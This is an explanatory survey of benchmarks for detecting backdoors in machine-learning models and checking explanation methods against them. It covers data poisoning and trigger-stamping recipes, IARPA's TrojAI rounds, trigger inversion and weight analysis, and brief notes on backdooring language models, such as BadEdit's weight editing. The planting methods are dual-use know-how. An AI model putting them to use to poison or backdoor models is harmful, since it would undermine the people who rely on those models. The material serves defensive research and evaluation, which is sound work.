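# Benchmarks for evaluating backdoor trigger detection and explanation methods

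## What a backdoor is and what the benchmarks measure

A backdoor (or trojan) is behaviour that someone has planted in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model otherwise works as it should. Backdoors are a security problem, and much research goes into tools for finding them. They are also useful to researchers, because whoever plants a backdoor knows where it is and can check whether a tool finds it. A backdoor benchmark is a set of models, some of them backdoored on purpose, with rules for scoring a tool's answers against what the builder planted.

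*What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) gives the simple example of a model that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. The model correctly classifies a photograph of a harvester. But when a small yellow square is pasted into the bottom right corner, it classifies that photograph, or any other, as "tench", a freshwater fish.

The yellow square is the trigger. "Tench" is the target label, the wrong output that the backdoor produces when the trigger is present. Two rates show whether the backdoor was planted successfully. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the target output, and clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants both to be high. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues,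 2017) gives a success rate above 90% as an example of an attacker's goal. Without a backdoor, VGG-16, a standard image-classification network, labels about 72% of ImageNet test photographs correctly. After Lin and colleagues trained in a backdoor with a 20-by-20-pixel grey-scale square as the trigger, it still labeled 70% of clean photographs correctly and gave the target label for 98% of photographs with the square in the corner.

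A trigger can be a patch, a colour filter over the whole image, a phrase in a text or an ordinary object. Chen and colleagues used a pair of reading glasses, which made a face-recognition system identify whoever wore them as one chosen person. The *TrojAI* page from IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, describes a classifier that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues but treats anyone with a military patch as a civilian. The trigger has to be rare in normal use, since a common one would worsen the model's everyday performance and make people suspicious.

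A model that keeps getting one class wrong may have a backdoor or may simply be badly trained, and Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of IARPA's programme, say that the two cases can be hard to tell apart. Adversarial examples resemble backdoors more closely. They are inputs that someone has altered, often invisibly, so that an untampered model misclassifies them. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, say that an adversarial alteration fits one image and does nothing on others, while a trigger works on arbitrary images, but only in a model that someone has trained to respond to it. This distinction does not always hold, because "universal" adversarial perturbations fool a model on many images at once, and Reese and colleagues concede that they behave very similarly to triggers. The difference is in how the model came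 to have the weakness, which nobody can look up for a model of unknown origin.

### Why benchmark builders plant the answer

Ordinary testing does not reveal a backdoor. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a user who pays someone else to train a model, or downloads a finished one, and accepts it if it scores well enough on a held-out set of images. Those images do not carry the trigger, so the backdoor never activates. To make the point they built a road-sign detector. An honestly trained version averaged 90.0% accuracy and the backdoored version 89.3%, a gap that few users would notice. Yet the backdoored one labelled 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs once a yellow square was on them. Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model called it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They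 took the note down afterwards.)

When a detector flags a downloaded model, the user cannot check the result by trying every possible input. Even finding a pattern that forces the model into one answer does not prove that anyone planted it, because honestly trained models can also have such weaknesses, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. Nobody can count a detector's hits and misses without knowing the history of each model.

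Explanations have the same problem. An attribution method scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output. For an image, the scores form a saliency map, usually drawn as a heat map. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) discusses a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which the map also highlights pixels on the leaf. The map is right if the model had learned that such butterflies come with leaves, and wrong if the model ignored the leaf. A hand-drawn box around the butterfly can't settle which is true, because it shows where the butterfly is, not what the model used. Another common check is to alter the highest-scoring pixels and see whether the model's confidence drops, but it may drop only because the altered picture looks like nothing in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could tell whether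 the model or the attribution method was at fault, so they turned to axioms instead.

A planted trigger avoids much of this. The benchmark's builder knows which models are backdoored, what the trigger looks like and which pixels it covers in each test image (the trigger mask), and this knowledge serves as the ground truth. The model labels the harvester photograph "harvester" without the square and "tench" with it, and nothing else in the picture has changed. A saliency map that explains "tench" by highlighting the hay is therefore wrong, and Lin and colleagues print such a map. The evidence that the square caused the output is stronger than the evidence about which of its pixels did. A model might respond only to one edge of the square, in which case a perfectly accurate map would not fill the mask.

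### Three questions, and what a method has to go on

Builders use such models to pose three different questions.

| Question | What the method receives | What it returns | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this model backdoored? | A finished model, sometimes with a few clean inputs | A yes or no, or a probability | The list of backdoored and clean models |
| What is its trigger? | A suspect model and some clean inputs | A candidate trigger, often with its target label | The trigger that the builder planted |
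| Which part of this input caused the output? | A model, one input with the trigger in it, and the output to explain | A score for each part of the input | The trigger mask for that input |

Someone inspecting a suspect model has clean inputs at best and must find the backdoor without having seen the trigger. An attribution method receives an input that already contains the trigger and only has to point to it. If the input is clean, there is no trigger to find. For the unaltered harvester photograph, the map from the backdoored model correctly highlighted the harvester and gave no sign of the backdoor. A method that scores well on triggered images may therefore be of little use to a buyer who has no such images.

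### Judging the model and reconstructing the trigger

Weight analysis uses statistics of a model's parameters to predict whether the model is backdoored, without running any input through it. The analyst computes statistics such as the mean, maximum and norm of each layer's weights for a collection of models known to be clean or backdoored. The analyst then trains a classifier, such as a random forest, to tell the two groups apart and applies it to new models.

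Reese and colleagues describe one reason a backdoor can be detected from a model's weights, which a team at the University of California, San Diego put to use. The last layer of an image classifier has one row of weights for each class. If a trigger works on images of every class, the model must assign to the target class both its normal images and triggered images from every other class. In most common architectures, this causes positive weights to accumulate in the target class's row, so the row's sum stands out from the others. Weight analysis can quickly indicate whether a model has a backdoor, but it doesn't by itself reveal what the trigger is.

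Trigger inversion is the search for an input pattern that makes a suspect model give a fixed output, in order to reconstruct its trigger. In the version that Wang and colleagues developed, the defender has the model and a set of correctly labelled clean images. The procedure picks a label, say "tench", and looks for the smallest patch that turns images of all other classes into tench. It finds the patch by gradients, which indicate how the output would shift if each pixel changed slightly. Then it repeats the search for every other label. In a clean model, turning every picture into a tench should take a large alteration. In a backdoored model there is a shortcut, and it is no bigger than the trigger. Write δᵢ for the size of the smallest alteration that moves every input to label i, t for the target label and |T| for the size of the planted trigger. Wang and colleagues then expect

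δₜ ≤ |T| ≪ δᵢ for every other label i.

An abnormally small patch is a sign of a backdoor, and its label is the target label. The patch is also the reconstructed trigger, so the same search can both detect a backdoor and reconstruct its trigger. However, the search requires a separate optimisation for each class, which means 1,000 optimisations for ImageNet.

The inequality rests on the assumptions that the trigger is small and that it works on inputs of every class. A colour filter over the whole image violates the first assumption. An attacker can violate the second by training the backdoor to act only on certain classes, and Wang and colleagues had to adapt their method to handle this case. The search also returns the smallest pattern that works, which may be smaller than the planted trigger or look different from it. This doesn't hinder detection, but it is a problem for a benchmark that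 grades the reconstruction by its similarity to the original trigger.

### Explaining a single prediction

Attribution methods fall into two families. Gradient methods look inside the model, and perturbation methods change the input and watch the output.

Plain backpropagation, the simplest gradient method, computes how steeply the output would change with each pixel and treats the pixels with a steep change as important. This goes wrong where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a function of one variable, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the method assigns x no importance, even though x is the function's only input.

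Integrated gradients, their remedy, starts from a neutral baseline input x′ (for images, usually a black one), moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and adds up the gradients on the way. The score of pixel i for a model F is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the one-variable example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, the full change in the output. In general, the scores of all the pixels add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline. This property helps check that the scores were computed correctly, but it does not guarantee that the map will single out a trigger.

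*Grad-CAM* (2016) takes its gradients at the last convolutional layer, where the network represents the image as a coarse grid of features. This produces a blurry map of the regions that counted towards a given class. If the trigger is a small square in a corner, the highlighted region may well extend past its edges.

Perturbation methods need no access to the model's internals. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced occlusion, which covers one part of the image after another with a grey square and records the model's output each time. When the grey square covers the yellow one, the score for "tench" should collapse. Feature ablation divides the input into groups of pixels and alters the pixels in each group together. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, which runs the model on many partial versions of the input, fits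 a simple linear model to the results and uses the linear model's weights as the scores. LIME works for any classifier, including text classifiers. All three methods need many runs of the model for each explanation. With occlusion and feature ablation, the user must also decide how to divide the image, and if the trigger straddles two pieces, neither piece will match it.

### From attack to test

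Most of these explanation methods predate backdoor attacks and were designed for other purposes. Data poisoning, which means planting altered examples in a model's training data, is also older, but Chen and colleagues point out that earlier poisoning attacks mostly aimed to make the whole model worse. The 2017 attacks left the model's normal performance intact. In August of that year, *BadNets* described an attacker who controls the entire training process. In December, Chen and colleagues described a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data. Adding about 50 poisoned examples to a training set of about 600,000 still gave a success rate above 90%.

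IARPA announced its TrojAI programme in February 2019, published the call for proposals in May and began work in 2020. The programme focused on inspecting finished models because organisations that buy or download a model often cannot see its training data. Testing competing detectors therefore required many models, both clean and backdoored.

In 2020 Lin, Lee and Celik used backdoored models to evaluate saliency maps. They ran seven attribution methods on 36 such models, in what was to their knowledge the first systematic study of its kind. The trigger served only as the known correct answer for scoring the maps. They planted it with the data poisoning method from the 2017 papers, which TrojAI's test team also used for its image classifiers.

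## How the backdoored test models are made

Data poisoning changes the training set but not the training procedure. The builder stamps the trigger on some of the training images, gives them the target label, and mixes them with the untouched images. The builder then trains a model on the mixture as usual and discards the model if tests show that it hasn't learned the backdoor.

### Stamping the trigger

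Lin and colleagues write the stamping step as

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · Δ

where x is the clean image, x′ the triggered image, Δ the trigger pattern and M the trigger mask. All four are grids of the same size, and the multiplication goes pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the image. Where it is 0, the image stays as it was. Take a grey-scale image of three by three pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, and put a chequered two-by-two trigger in its bottom right corner:

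```
     x              M            Δ             x′
0.2 0.4 0.6       0 0 0        0 0 0       0.2 0.4 0.6
0.3 0.5 0.7       0 1 1        0 1 0       0.3 1.0 0.0
0.1 0.8 0.9       0 1 1        0 0 1       0.1 0.0 1.0
```

The top left pixel stays at (1 − 0) × 0.2 + 0 × 0 = 0.2. The centre pixel becomes (1 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 1, which is white. The pixel to its right drops from 0.7 to 0 because black inside the mask is part of the trigger, while the zeros of Δ outside the mask have no effect. A mask value between 0 and 1 blends the image with the trigger, which makes the trigger partly transparent. For example, a mask value of 0.5 at the centre would give a pixel value of 0.75.

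Colour images need a pattern for each colour channel. To move the trigger, the builder shifts the pattern and the block of ones in M together. If the position varies from image to image, the builder has to store a mask for each image, because a saliency map will have to match it. A colour filter over the whole image doesn't fit the formula as neatly, because each pixel's new value depends on its old value rather than on a fixed pattern.

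*The TrojAI Software Framework* (Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley, 2020) describes software that lets users chain together operations that alter an image (rotate it, resize it, apply a filter) and operations that paste one image into another, at a fixed or random place. Convincing triggers are harder to add to photographs of real scenes. Gu and colleagues could scale their stickers to the size of each road sign, but couldn't tilt them to match, because their data set did not record the sign's angle.

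### Relabelling, mixing and training

The new label determines what the backdoor does. Besides the stop-sign attack, Gu and colleagues trained a model on signs of every kind with the trigger sticker on them, each given a random wrong label. That model learns to misclassify signs whenever the sticker is present, so a detector has no single target label to look for.

Karra and colleagues' software keeps three tables, for the training images, the clean test images and the triggered test images. Each row describes one image and holds the file, the true label, the label used in training and a flag for whether the image contains the trigger. The two labels differ only for triggered images that the builder has relabelled.

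Training then minimises the ordinary classification error over the whole mixture. If F is the model, ℓ the error on one image, y the true label and yₜ the target label, the quantity to minimise is

Σ ℓ(F(x), y) over the clean images + Σ ℓ(F(x′), yₜ) over the triggered images.

The model learns the trigger as it would any other useful feature, because the trigger is the feature that best predicts which images carry the changed label. The training loss has no special term that rewards having a backdoor.

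### Checking the model before admitting it

The basic checks are clean accuracy and attack success rate. Karra and colleagues also measure clean accuracy on only the classes whose images received the trigger. Overall accuracy can hide damage to those classes. If a ten-class model starts to misclassify a fifth of the clean images in one class, its overall accuracy drops by only about two percentage points.

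The attack success rate should exclude images that already belong to the target class, since the model gives them the target label with or without a trigger. Including them makes little difference with 1,000 classes, but with five equally common classes, a perfect clean model that ignored the trigger would have a 20% attack success rate.

Many models fail these checks. Karra and colleagues trained 2,160 small classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to read a 4 as a 5 when a trigger was present. They made 15 models for each of 144 combinations of trigger, placement, rotation, poisoning rate and batch size (the number of images in each training step), and kept those that reached 95% accuracy on both clean and triggered images. At least 11 of every 15 models passed when the trigger was a backwards Greek lambda in a fixed place, but only about 2 in 15 passed when the lambda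 could appear anywhere and the poisoning rate was 50%.

If no one checks that the attacks succeeded, the ground-truth labels can be wrong. In TrojAI's first round, a software bug caused some models to be labelled "poisoned" even though their training images contained no trigger. NIST, the US standards institute that ran the programme's tests, reported four such models in its notice to participants, but its page for the round lists six. A detector that correctly called one of these models clean would have lost points.

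### TrojAI's artificial road scenes

For the early rounds of TrojAI, the test team made each image by pasting an invented traffic sign onto a photograph of a street. In triggered images, it also added a coloured polygon. The classifier had to name the sign. Because the team had placed every element itself, it knew exactly what was in each image and could vary one element at a time.

NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, the data page for the first round, describes a public training set of 1,000 models, each of which classifies five signs drawn from a pool of 600. Half the models had a backdoor. The trigger was a polygon with 3 to 12 sides in a single random colour, placed on the sign and covering about 6% or 20% of it. Poisoned images made up about 10% or 50% of the target class. The team also varied the weather, the viewing angle and the sign's position, rotated the images by up to 30 degrees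 and added noise. The models' accuracy on clean images was above 99%.

The second round loosened most of these settings. According to NIST's *image-classification-aug2020*, the models had between 5 and 25 classes and used 22 network designs, up from three in the first round. The poisoned share ranged from 1% to 50%, and some triggers were filters applied to the whole picture. Every model in the training set came with a file stating whether it was backdoored and another recording how the team had made it. Models with a polygon trigger also came with a picture of the polygon.

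Artificial scenes make it much easier to train a classifier to 99% accuracy. High accuracy matters for a benchmark because ordinary mistakes are easy to confuse with the effects of a backdoor. But artificial scenes are less realistic, so a detector that works on models trained on pasted signs, each with a flat polygon on it, may not work on a model trained on photographs.

### Which classes a trigger affects

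The simplest backdoor in the TrojAI models maps one source class to one target class, which the test team called a one-to-one mapping. For example, a polygon on sign 2 makes the model classify it as sign 3. A model can have several of these mappings, such as one polygon that turns sign 2 into sign 3 and a different one that turns sign 5 into sign 1. One source class can also have two targets, so that a red polygon turns sign 2 into sign 3 and a blue one turns it into sign 4. The two polygons then have to look different enough for the model to tell them apart. Models with several triggers were introduced in the fourth round, which TrojAI (2020) announced in *Round4 Is Now Live*, with up to four triggers per model. The team could have added more but worried about also introducing ordinary misclassifications.

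With a global trigger, the model gives the same target label to any sign that carries the polygon. A class-conditional trigger works only on signs from its source class, and the polygon should not change the model's output on any other sign. In the second round, triggers affected one class, two classes or all of them. From the fourth round, the team could add further conditions, such as the trigger's colour or its place on the sign.

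Class-conditional triggers need an extra step in the poisoning. Suppose the only training images with a polygon are pictures of sign 2, relabelled as sign 3. The model could learn the intended rule, "sign 2 with a polygon is sign 3", or a broader one, "anything with a polygon is sign 3". Both fit the training data perfectly, but the broader rule is simpler because it doesn't require the model to recognise the sign underneath. If the model learns the broader rule, the builder has accidentally made a global trigger, and the recorded ground truth is wrong about which classes it affects.

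To prevent this, the test team also put the polygon on images of other classes and left their labels correct. A model that has learned the broad rule gets all of these images wrong, so training pushes it towards the narrow one. The eleventh round used more of these harmless triggers to make the real triggers "more targeted and specific", according to NIST's *image classification sep2022*. Some rounds also put them into clean models. NIST's *object-detection-feb2023*, the data page for the thirteenth round, lists harmless triggers both in clean models and in invalid configurations, such as the right shape in the wrong colour. If clean models were also trained on images with polygons, a detector can't pick out the backdoored models just by checking whether a model recognises polygons.

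The choice of mapping affects how hard the test is. The basic version of Wang and colleagues' search suits a global trigger. For a class-conditional trigger, the tool has to search over pairs of source and target classes, so 25 classes require searching 600 ordered pairs instead of 25 labels.

### Clean models for comparison

About half of the TrojAI models are clean, because otherwise a detector could get a perfect score by calling every model backdoored. The clean models also have to resemble the backdoored ones in everything except the backdoor. If the backdoored models were less accurate on average, a detector could score well by picking out the inaccurate models, but it would be useless against a competent attacker. The test team regarded error rate as one of the main possible confounders of this kind and tried to keep accuracy high in both groups.

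An accurate clean model can still have natural trojans, which a trigger inversion tool would report as planted triggers. In October 2020, Kulp-McDowall told participants that the programme was moving to its third round partly because of "concerns over false positives in the Round 2 data" (*Round 3 is Now Live!*).

The third round kept the design of the second and added adversarial training, which repeatedly finds small changes to the training images that make the current model misclassify them, then trains the model on the changed images with their correct labels. NIST's *image-classification-dec2020* lists two algorithms for this. The changes had a strength of 4, 8 or 16 steps on a brightness scale of 255, and the team applied them to 10% or 30% of the training batches.

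Adversarial training was meant to widen the difference between accidental weak spots and the planted trigger by making the weak spots harder to exploit while leaving the trigger working. Teams still had to filter out false alarms throughout the programme, and many of these were plain misclassification errors. Adversarial training also makes the benchmark a little easier than real life, because a detector tuned on hardened models may raise more false alarms on models trained without it.

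### Training from scratch or fine-tuning

The builder can train a model on poisoned data from random starting weights, or fine-tune a finished model by continuing its training on poisoned data. Both methods plant the backdoor, but they leave different traces in the weights, so different detectors work better on each kind of model.

Two models trained from scratch with different random seeds end up with very different weights even if they do the same job, so the effect of a backdoor is hard to spot among the other differences. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. If the builder fine-tuned a collection of models from one public model, an analyst can subtract the public model's weights from each suspect's and examine the difference, which comes almost entirely from the fine-tuning. The test team found that this made detection significantly easier, and that weight analysis was well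 suited to fine-tuned models. Trigger inversion, which works from how a model responds to inputs and so doesn't need a reference model, did better on models trained from scratch.

The team trained models from scratch whenever it could, because it considered this the more challenging and realistic test. The exceptions were the object-detection rounds, which were among the first to start from public pre-trained models, and every round with large language models, which were too expensive to train from scratch. The case for realism is weaker than the case for difficulty, because one threat the programme had in mind was somebody who downloads a public model, fine-tunes a backdoor into it and uploads it again under a similar name. A defender facing that attack may well have the original model, an advantage that is lost when the test models are trained from scratch. A ranking of detectors from a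 round with fine-tuned models can't be carried over to models trained from scratch, or vice versa.

An attacker can also skip training and edit the weights directly. BadEdit, which does this to language models, needs only 15 clean examples and their triggered versions, and often reaches an attack success rate near 100%.

### How many models, and which ones are missing

Over the whole programme, the team made 19,264 models for its rounds, about half of them backdoored. They range from networks with a few small layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters, and take up about 3.3 terabytes. The team made another 28,235 models that it didn't use in any round.

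| Task | Models in the rounds | Leftover models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Text tasks such as sentiment classification and question answering | 6,882 | 17,960 |
| Image classification | 6,790 | 2,702 |
| Cyber security | 2,568 | 5,469 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,912 | 985 |
| Object detection | 918 | 1,119 |
| Large language models | 194 | none listed |
| Total | 19,264 | 28,235 |

According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), some of the leftover models were surplus, while others missed the release criteria for accuracy or attack success. More than half of the leftovers come from one round on sentiment classification in March 2021. NIST published the collection with a warning that the models may be poorly trained and unfit for their stated purpose, so anyone using them has to check the records for each one.

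Admission checks of this kind also select for backdoors that work almost every time. This is somewhat realistic, since a trigger that fails a third of the time is of limited use and an attacker would probably apply much the same filter. But the benchmark then measures how well a tool finds strong backdoors. The checks exclude models with weak or half-learned backdoors, which might come from a small amount of poisoned data that nobody checked.

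### Object detectors

An object detector marks every object in an image with a labelled box, so a backdoor can alter the box as well as the label. In the thirteenth TrojAI round, the trigger could change a box's label, delete the box, shift the box by its own size in a chosen compass direction, or add a box around the trigger where there was no object. To make a model delete boxes, the builder stamps the trigger on objects in the training images and removes those objects' boxes from the annotations. In one of the team's examples, the model finds every zebra in a herd except the one with the trigger on it.

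In these models, "local" and "global" describe which objects a trigger affects, not which classes. A local trigger affects only the object it sits on. A global trigger affects every object of the source class in the image, and the builder can place it in the background, far from all of them. This makes it harder for an attribution method to locate the evidence. If a patch in the sky makes all the cars disappear, the method should attribute a missing car to the patch, but the detector outputs no box for that car that the method could explain.

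### Agents that learn from reward

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by acting in an environment and collecting rewards. The builder poisons the reward, because there is no fixed set of labelled examples to poison. Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025) did this in four simulated environments in *Backdoors in DRL* (deep reinforcement learning). The simplest is LavaWorld, a small grid in which the agent has to reach a green square without stepping into lava, seeing only the seven-by-seven block of squares in front of it. Normally, the agent earns a reward for reaching the green square, and the reward is larger the sooner it gets there. In the poisoned version, it earns the reward for stepping into lava and nothing for reaching the green square. Eight clean copies of the environment and two poisoned ones run in parallel during training, which has the same effect as mixing clean and triggered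 images.

The trigger in LavaWorld is a change to all the numbers in the agent's observation, such as multiplying them by a constant. To use it, an attacker would have to intercept the data between the sensor and the network. Randomized LavaWorld has a more practical trigger. Ten lava squares are placed at random, and the trigger is five of them forming a cross. This could happen by chance, though rarely, and an attacker could arrange it without touching the agent's electronics. When the agent sees the cross, it is meant to step into one of those five squares.

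This backdoor was much harder to plant. Ashcraft and colleagues compared large batches of models, using 95% success as the threshold for learning. In Randomized LavaWorld, all 496 clean agents learned their task, but only 99 of 741 backdoored agents learned to respond to the trigger. In plain LavaWorld, 242 of 450 backdoored agents did.

Measuring attack success is also harder than for images, because an agent may reach the green square without ever having the cross in view. Ashcraft and colleagues tracked what each agent had seen so that they could score such episodes as correct. This is presumably why clean agents scored 23% to 25% on the poisoned task. Without these clean agents for comparison, the backdoor would seem to account for all of the 93% scored by the backdoored agents that passed selection.

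In another environment, Colorful Memory, the main trigger is a particular colouring of nine wall squares. The backdoored agents often reacted to similar colourings too, so Ashcraft and colleagues changed four of the eight clean copies to show the trigger with a few squares in the wrong colour, and kept the normal reward in those copies. This is the same remedy as putting the polygon on other road signs with their correct labels.

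### Malware classifiers

Malware classifiers have to be backdoored without the relabelling step. Security companies train these models partly on files that the public submits, and they get the labels from a pool of existing antivirus programs. As Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Exploring Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, an attacker can submit any file but has little control over how those programs label it. So the attacker puts the trigger into harmless files, which the programs correctly label "benign". The classifier learns to associate the trigger with harmless software, and the attacker later adds the same trigger to real malware.

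A trigger here is a combination of values for a few of a file's features, such as its size or the number of its sections. The classifier can recognize the poisoned files as benign from their other features, so it might never learn to rely on an arbitrary trigger. Severi and colleagues therefore chose the trigger's features with SHAP, an attribution method based on game theory that estimates how much each feature pushes a prediction towards one class or the other. The attack succeeded more than 97% of the time with a trigger of 8 features out of 2,351 and poisoned files making up 1% of the training set.

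The file must also still work. Unlike an image, whose pixels can take any value, a program may no longer run after arbitrary changes to its features, or no file with those features may exist. TrojAI's test team followed the same approach for classifiers of PDF files, using between 3 and 30 of the most important features, and kept only poisoned examples that a tool could turn back into a valid PDF. For Android apps, the team restricted the trigger to hardware components and permissions in the app's manifest, the file in which an app declares what it needs. For network traffic, it changed only the content of the packets, not their headers.

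Choosing trigger features by importance makes it harder to test explanations on these models, because those features already mattered to a clean model. An attribution method that highlights them may have found the backdoor, or only features that any malware classifier uses. Its overlap with the planted trigger would be the same in either case.

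## How shape, colour, size and location affect learning and detection

The builder also has to decide what the trigger looks like and where it goes. This choice affects whether the model learns the backdoor and, separately, whether a detector finds it. Researchers have often studied learning by changing one property, retraining the model and measuring attack success again. The evidence about detection is more limited, and much of it comes from reviewing which models detectors got wrong, when those models differed in dozens of ways at once.

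In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) ran a controlled experiment on how networks learn triggers. They stamped squares on images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in 10 classes) and TinyImageNet (photographs in 200 classes). The squares came in three sizes, three colours (black, white and a randomly picked green) and five positions (the four corners and the middle). They poisoned 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% of the training images, used four standard networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) and trained each combination five times. They count 11,120 backdoored models, including some with triggers that cover the whole image, and 60 clean models.

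Abad and colleagues used transfer learning, a common shortcut that freezes most layers of a trained network and retrains the rest. Frozen layers can't adapt to the trigger, so the backdoor is harder to plant. When they froze AlexNet as heavily as the other three networks, attack success was close to zero, and they had to free more layers to get a usable result. Their success rates may therefore be lower than other training methods would give. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, a later study that shares two authors with the first, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) poisoned only 0.3% of the images. A patch still reached 100% attack success on CIFAR-10 and 94% on TinyImageNet with a smaller network, ResNet-18.

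Patches reduced clean accuracy very little in either study. In the 2023 experiment, the average loss was under one percentage point for almost every network and data set. The largest was about two points, for ResNet on TinyImageNet at the highest poisoning rate (84.0% to 81.9%). A patch's properties therefore mainly affect attack success.

### Size

A trigger's size in pixels means little without the size of the image, because a trigger that is conspicuous in a small image might be useless in a large one. A 3-by-3 square covers 0.9% of a 32-by-32 image, about the same share as a 20-by-20 square in a 224-by-224 image (0.8%). A 60-by-60 square covers 7.2% of the larger image. Abad and colleagues set the side of the square to 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's side, or 0.16%, 0.36% or 0.64% of its area. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025), which studies models that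 handle both images and text, likewise sets the side to a sixteenth of the image's shorter side.

Abad and colleagues tested a narrow range of trigger sizes, but size often determined whether the backdoor worked. With 1% of the images poisoned, the attack success rate on ResNet rose from 40% to over 90% when a black square in the bottom right corner grew from 0.36% to 0.64% of the image. On MNIST, the rate on AlexNet stayed at about 10% with the two smaller white squares, roughly what a ten-class model would score by ignoring the trigger, but reached as much as 80% with the largest. Abad and colleagues concluded that size matters more than the poisoning rate.

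*TrojanZoo* (2020), which ran many attacks and defences through the same tests, seems to contradict this. On CIFAR-10, enlarging the trigger from 2 by 2 to 5 by 5 pixels raised the success of most attacks by less than 10%. Both findings can be true if attack success rises steeply up to a certain trigger size and then levels off. *Invisibility Cloak* (2024) found this pattern in models that locate people's joints in photographs.

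| Experiment | Sizes tried, as a share of the image | Effect of a larger trigger on attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Abad and colleagues | 0.16% to 0.64% | Often large, in some cases from 10% to over 80% |
| *Invisibility Cloak* | 0.006% to 1.6% | Rises, then levels off at 0.4% |
| *TrojanZoo* | 0.4% to 2.4% | Under 10% for most attacks |

However, there is no universal minimum trigger size. In *TrojanZoo*, a solid 3-by-3-pixel trigger covering 0.02% of the image had a 90% attack success rate on a ten-class selection of ImageNet. Some of the squares tested by Abad and colleagues covered over twenty times that share of the image and failed completely.

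A large patch can also change the output of a model that has no backdoor. *BadBone* (2026) attacks pre-trained image networks that other people then adapt to their own tasks. It found that clean networks gave the target label for 13.5% of images with a trigger of size 5 and 17.0% with a trigger of size 10. Backdoored networks gave it for 98% with larger triggers, so the backdoor caused most of those outputs. But if an attack is weak, a benchmark builder who doesn't run the same triggered images through a clean model could easily mistake disruption by the patch for evidence that the model learned the trigger.

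A large trigger should be a problem for detectors that look for an unusually small patch. *CatchBackdoor* (2021) tested this by enlarging the trigger from 3 by 3 to 22 by 22 pixels while keeping the poisoning rate at 5%. Neural Cleanse (Wang and colleagues' method) and K-Arm, a related search, were less robust to the change than CatchBackdoor, which looks for suspicious paths through the network. The comparison was controlled, but it comes from CatchBackdoor's own developers, and their largest trigger covers 47% of a CIFAR-10 image and 62% of an MNIST image. It provides little evidence about triggers that cover less than 1% of the image, the range used in most of the learning experiments.

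### Location

Abad and colleagues found no position that was best on every dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the smaller squares did worse in the middle, where they overlap the digit or object, but position hardly mattered for the largest square. On TinyImageNet, squares in the middle worked, while those in the corners mostly had an attack success near zero. Abad and colleagues suggest that this is because the objects in TinyImageNet are often off-centre. That could explain why the middle is no worse than elsewhere, but not why the corners fail. Lin and colleagues' square worked on 98% of ImageNet photographs when placed in the bottom right corner, so corner squares can work on photographs. The frozen layers may explain why they failed on TinyImageNet.

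Later experiments found that location mattered less. *BadBone* got similar results with the trigger in the centre and in the bottom right corner. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested six placements, one of them random, at four sizes each, and the attack remained effective in all 24 combinations.

*Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) describes a model that learned a trigger in one fixed place. Moving the trigger by two or three pixels in the test images reduced attack success from 100% to below 50%. A benchmark builder who crops or resizes the test images differently from the training images could therefore stop a backdoor from working even though the model had learned it well.

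Training with the trigger in random places can prevent this. In *Explainability Matters* (2021), a chest X-ray classifier learned a small black trigger that could appear anywhere in the image, with an attack success rate of at least 96%. But few of Karra and colleagues' digit classifiers learned a lambda-shaped trigger when it was placed randomly.

TrojAI also made some triggers depend on location. According to Reese and colleagues, a spatial-conditional trigger works only in a certain part of the image, such as the bottom left of the traffic sign. The same polygon anywhere else should have no effect. The model learns this condition much as it learns a class-conditional trigger, from extra training images that have the polygon in the wrong place and the correct label. An inversion tool that pastes its candidate patterns in one standard position could try the right polygon without activating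 the backdoor.

### Colour

Colour matters most when it determines how well the trigger stands out. On MNIST, a black square in a corner mostly fails because the background is also black, while a white one works. On CIFAR-10, Abad and colleagues found that the smallest square at the lowest poisoning rate gave about 10% attack success on GoogLeNet when it was black and almost 90% when it was white. The two squares were in different corners, so this comparison doesn't isolate colour, but they report the same advantage for small white squares when both colours were in the top right. On TinyImageNet, the green square did best and was the only one to get attack success up to 40% in some corner tests.

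*Invisibility Cloak* tested five colours and found that attack success was lowest for black and white. Both are common in photographs, so a small patch of either may be hard for the model to distinguish from the scene.

*BadDet+* (2026) tested colour on models that find traffic signs in street photographs and got a different result. The original trigger was a blue square, and the variants were green, red, yellow and multi-coloured. Red and yellow blend in with many traffic signs, yet they worked about as well as the others, and blue often had the lowest attack success. The only notable side effect was that DINO, one of the two detectors, lost some accuracy with the multi-coloured square.

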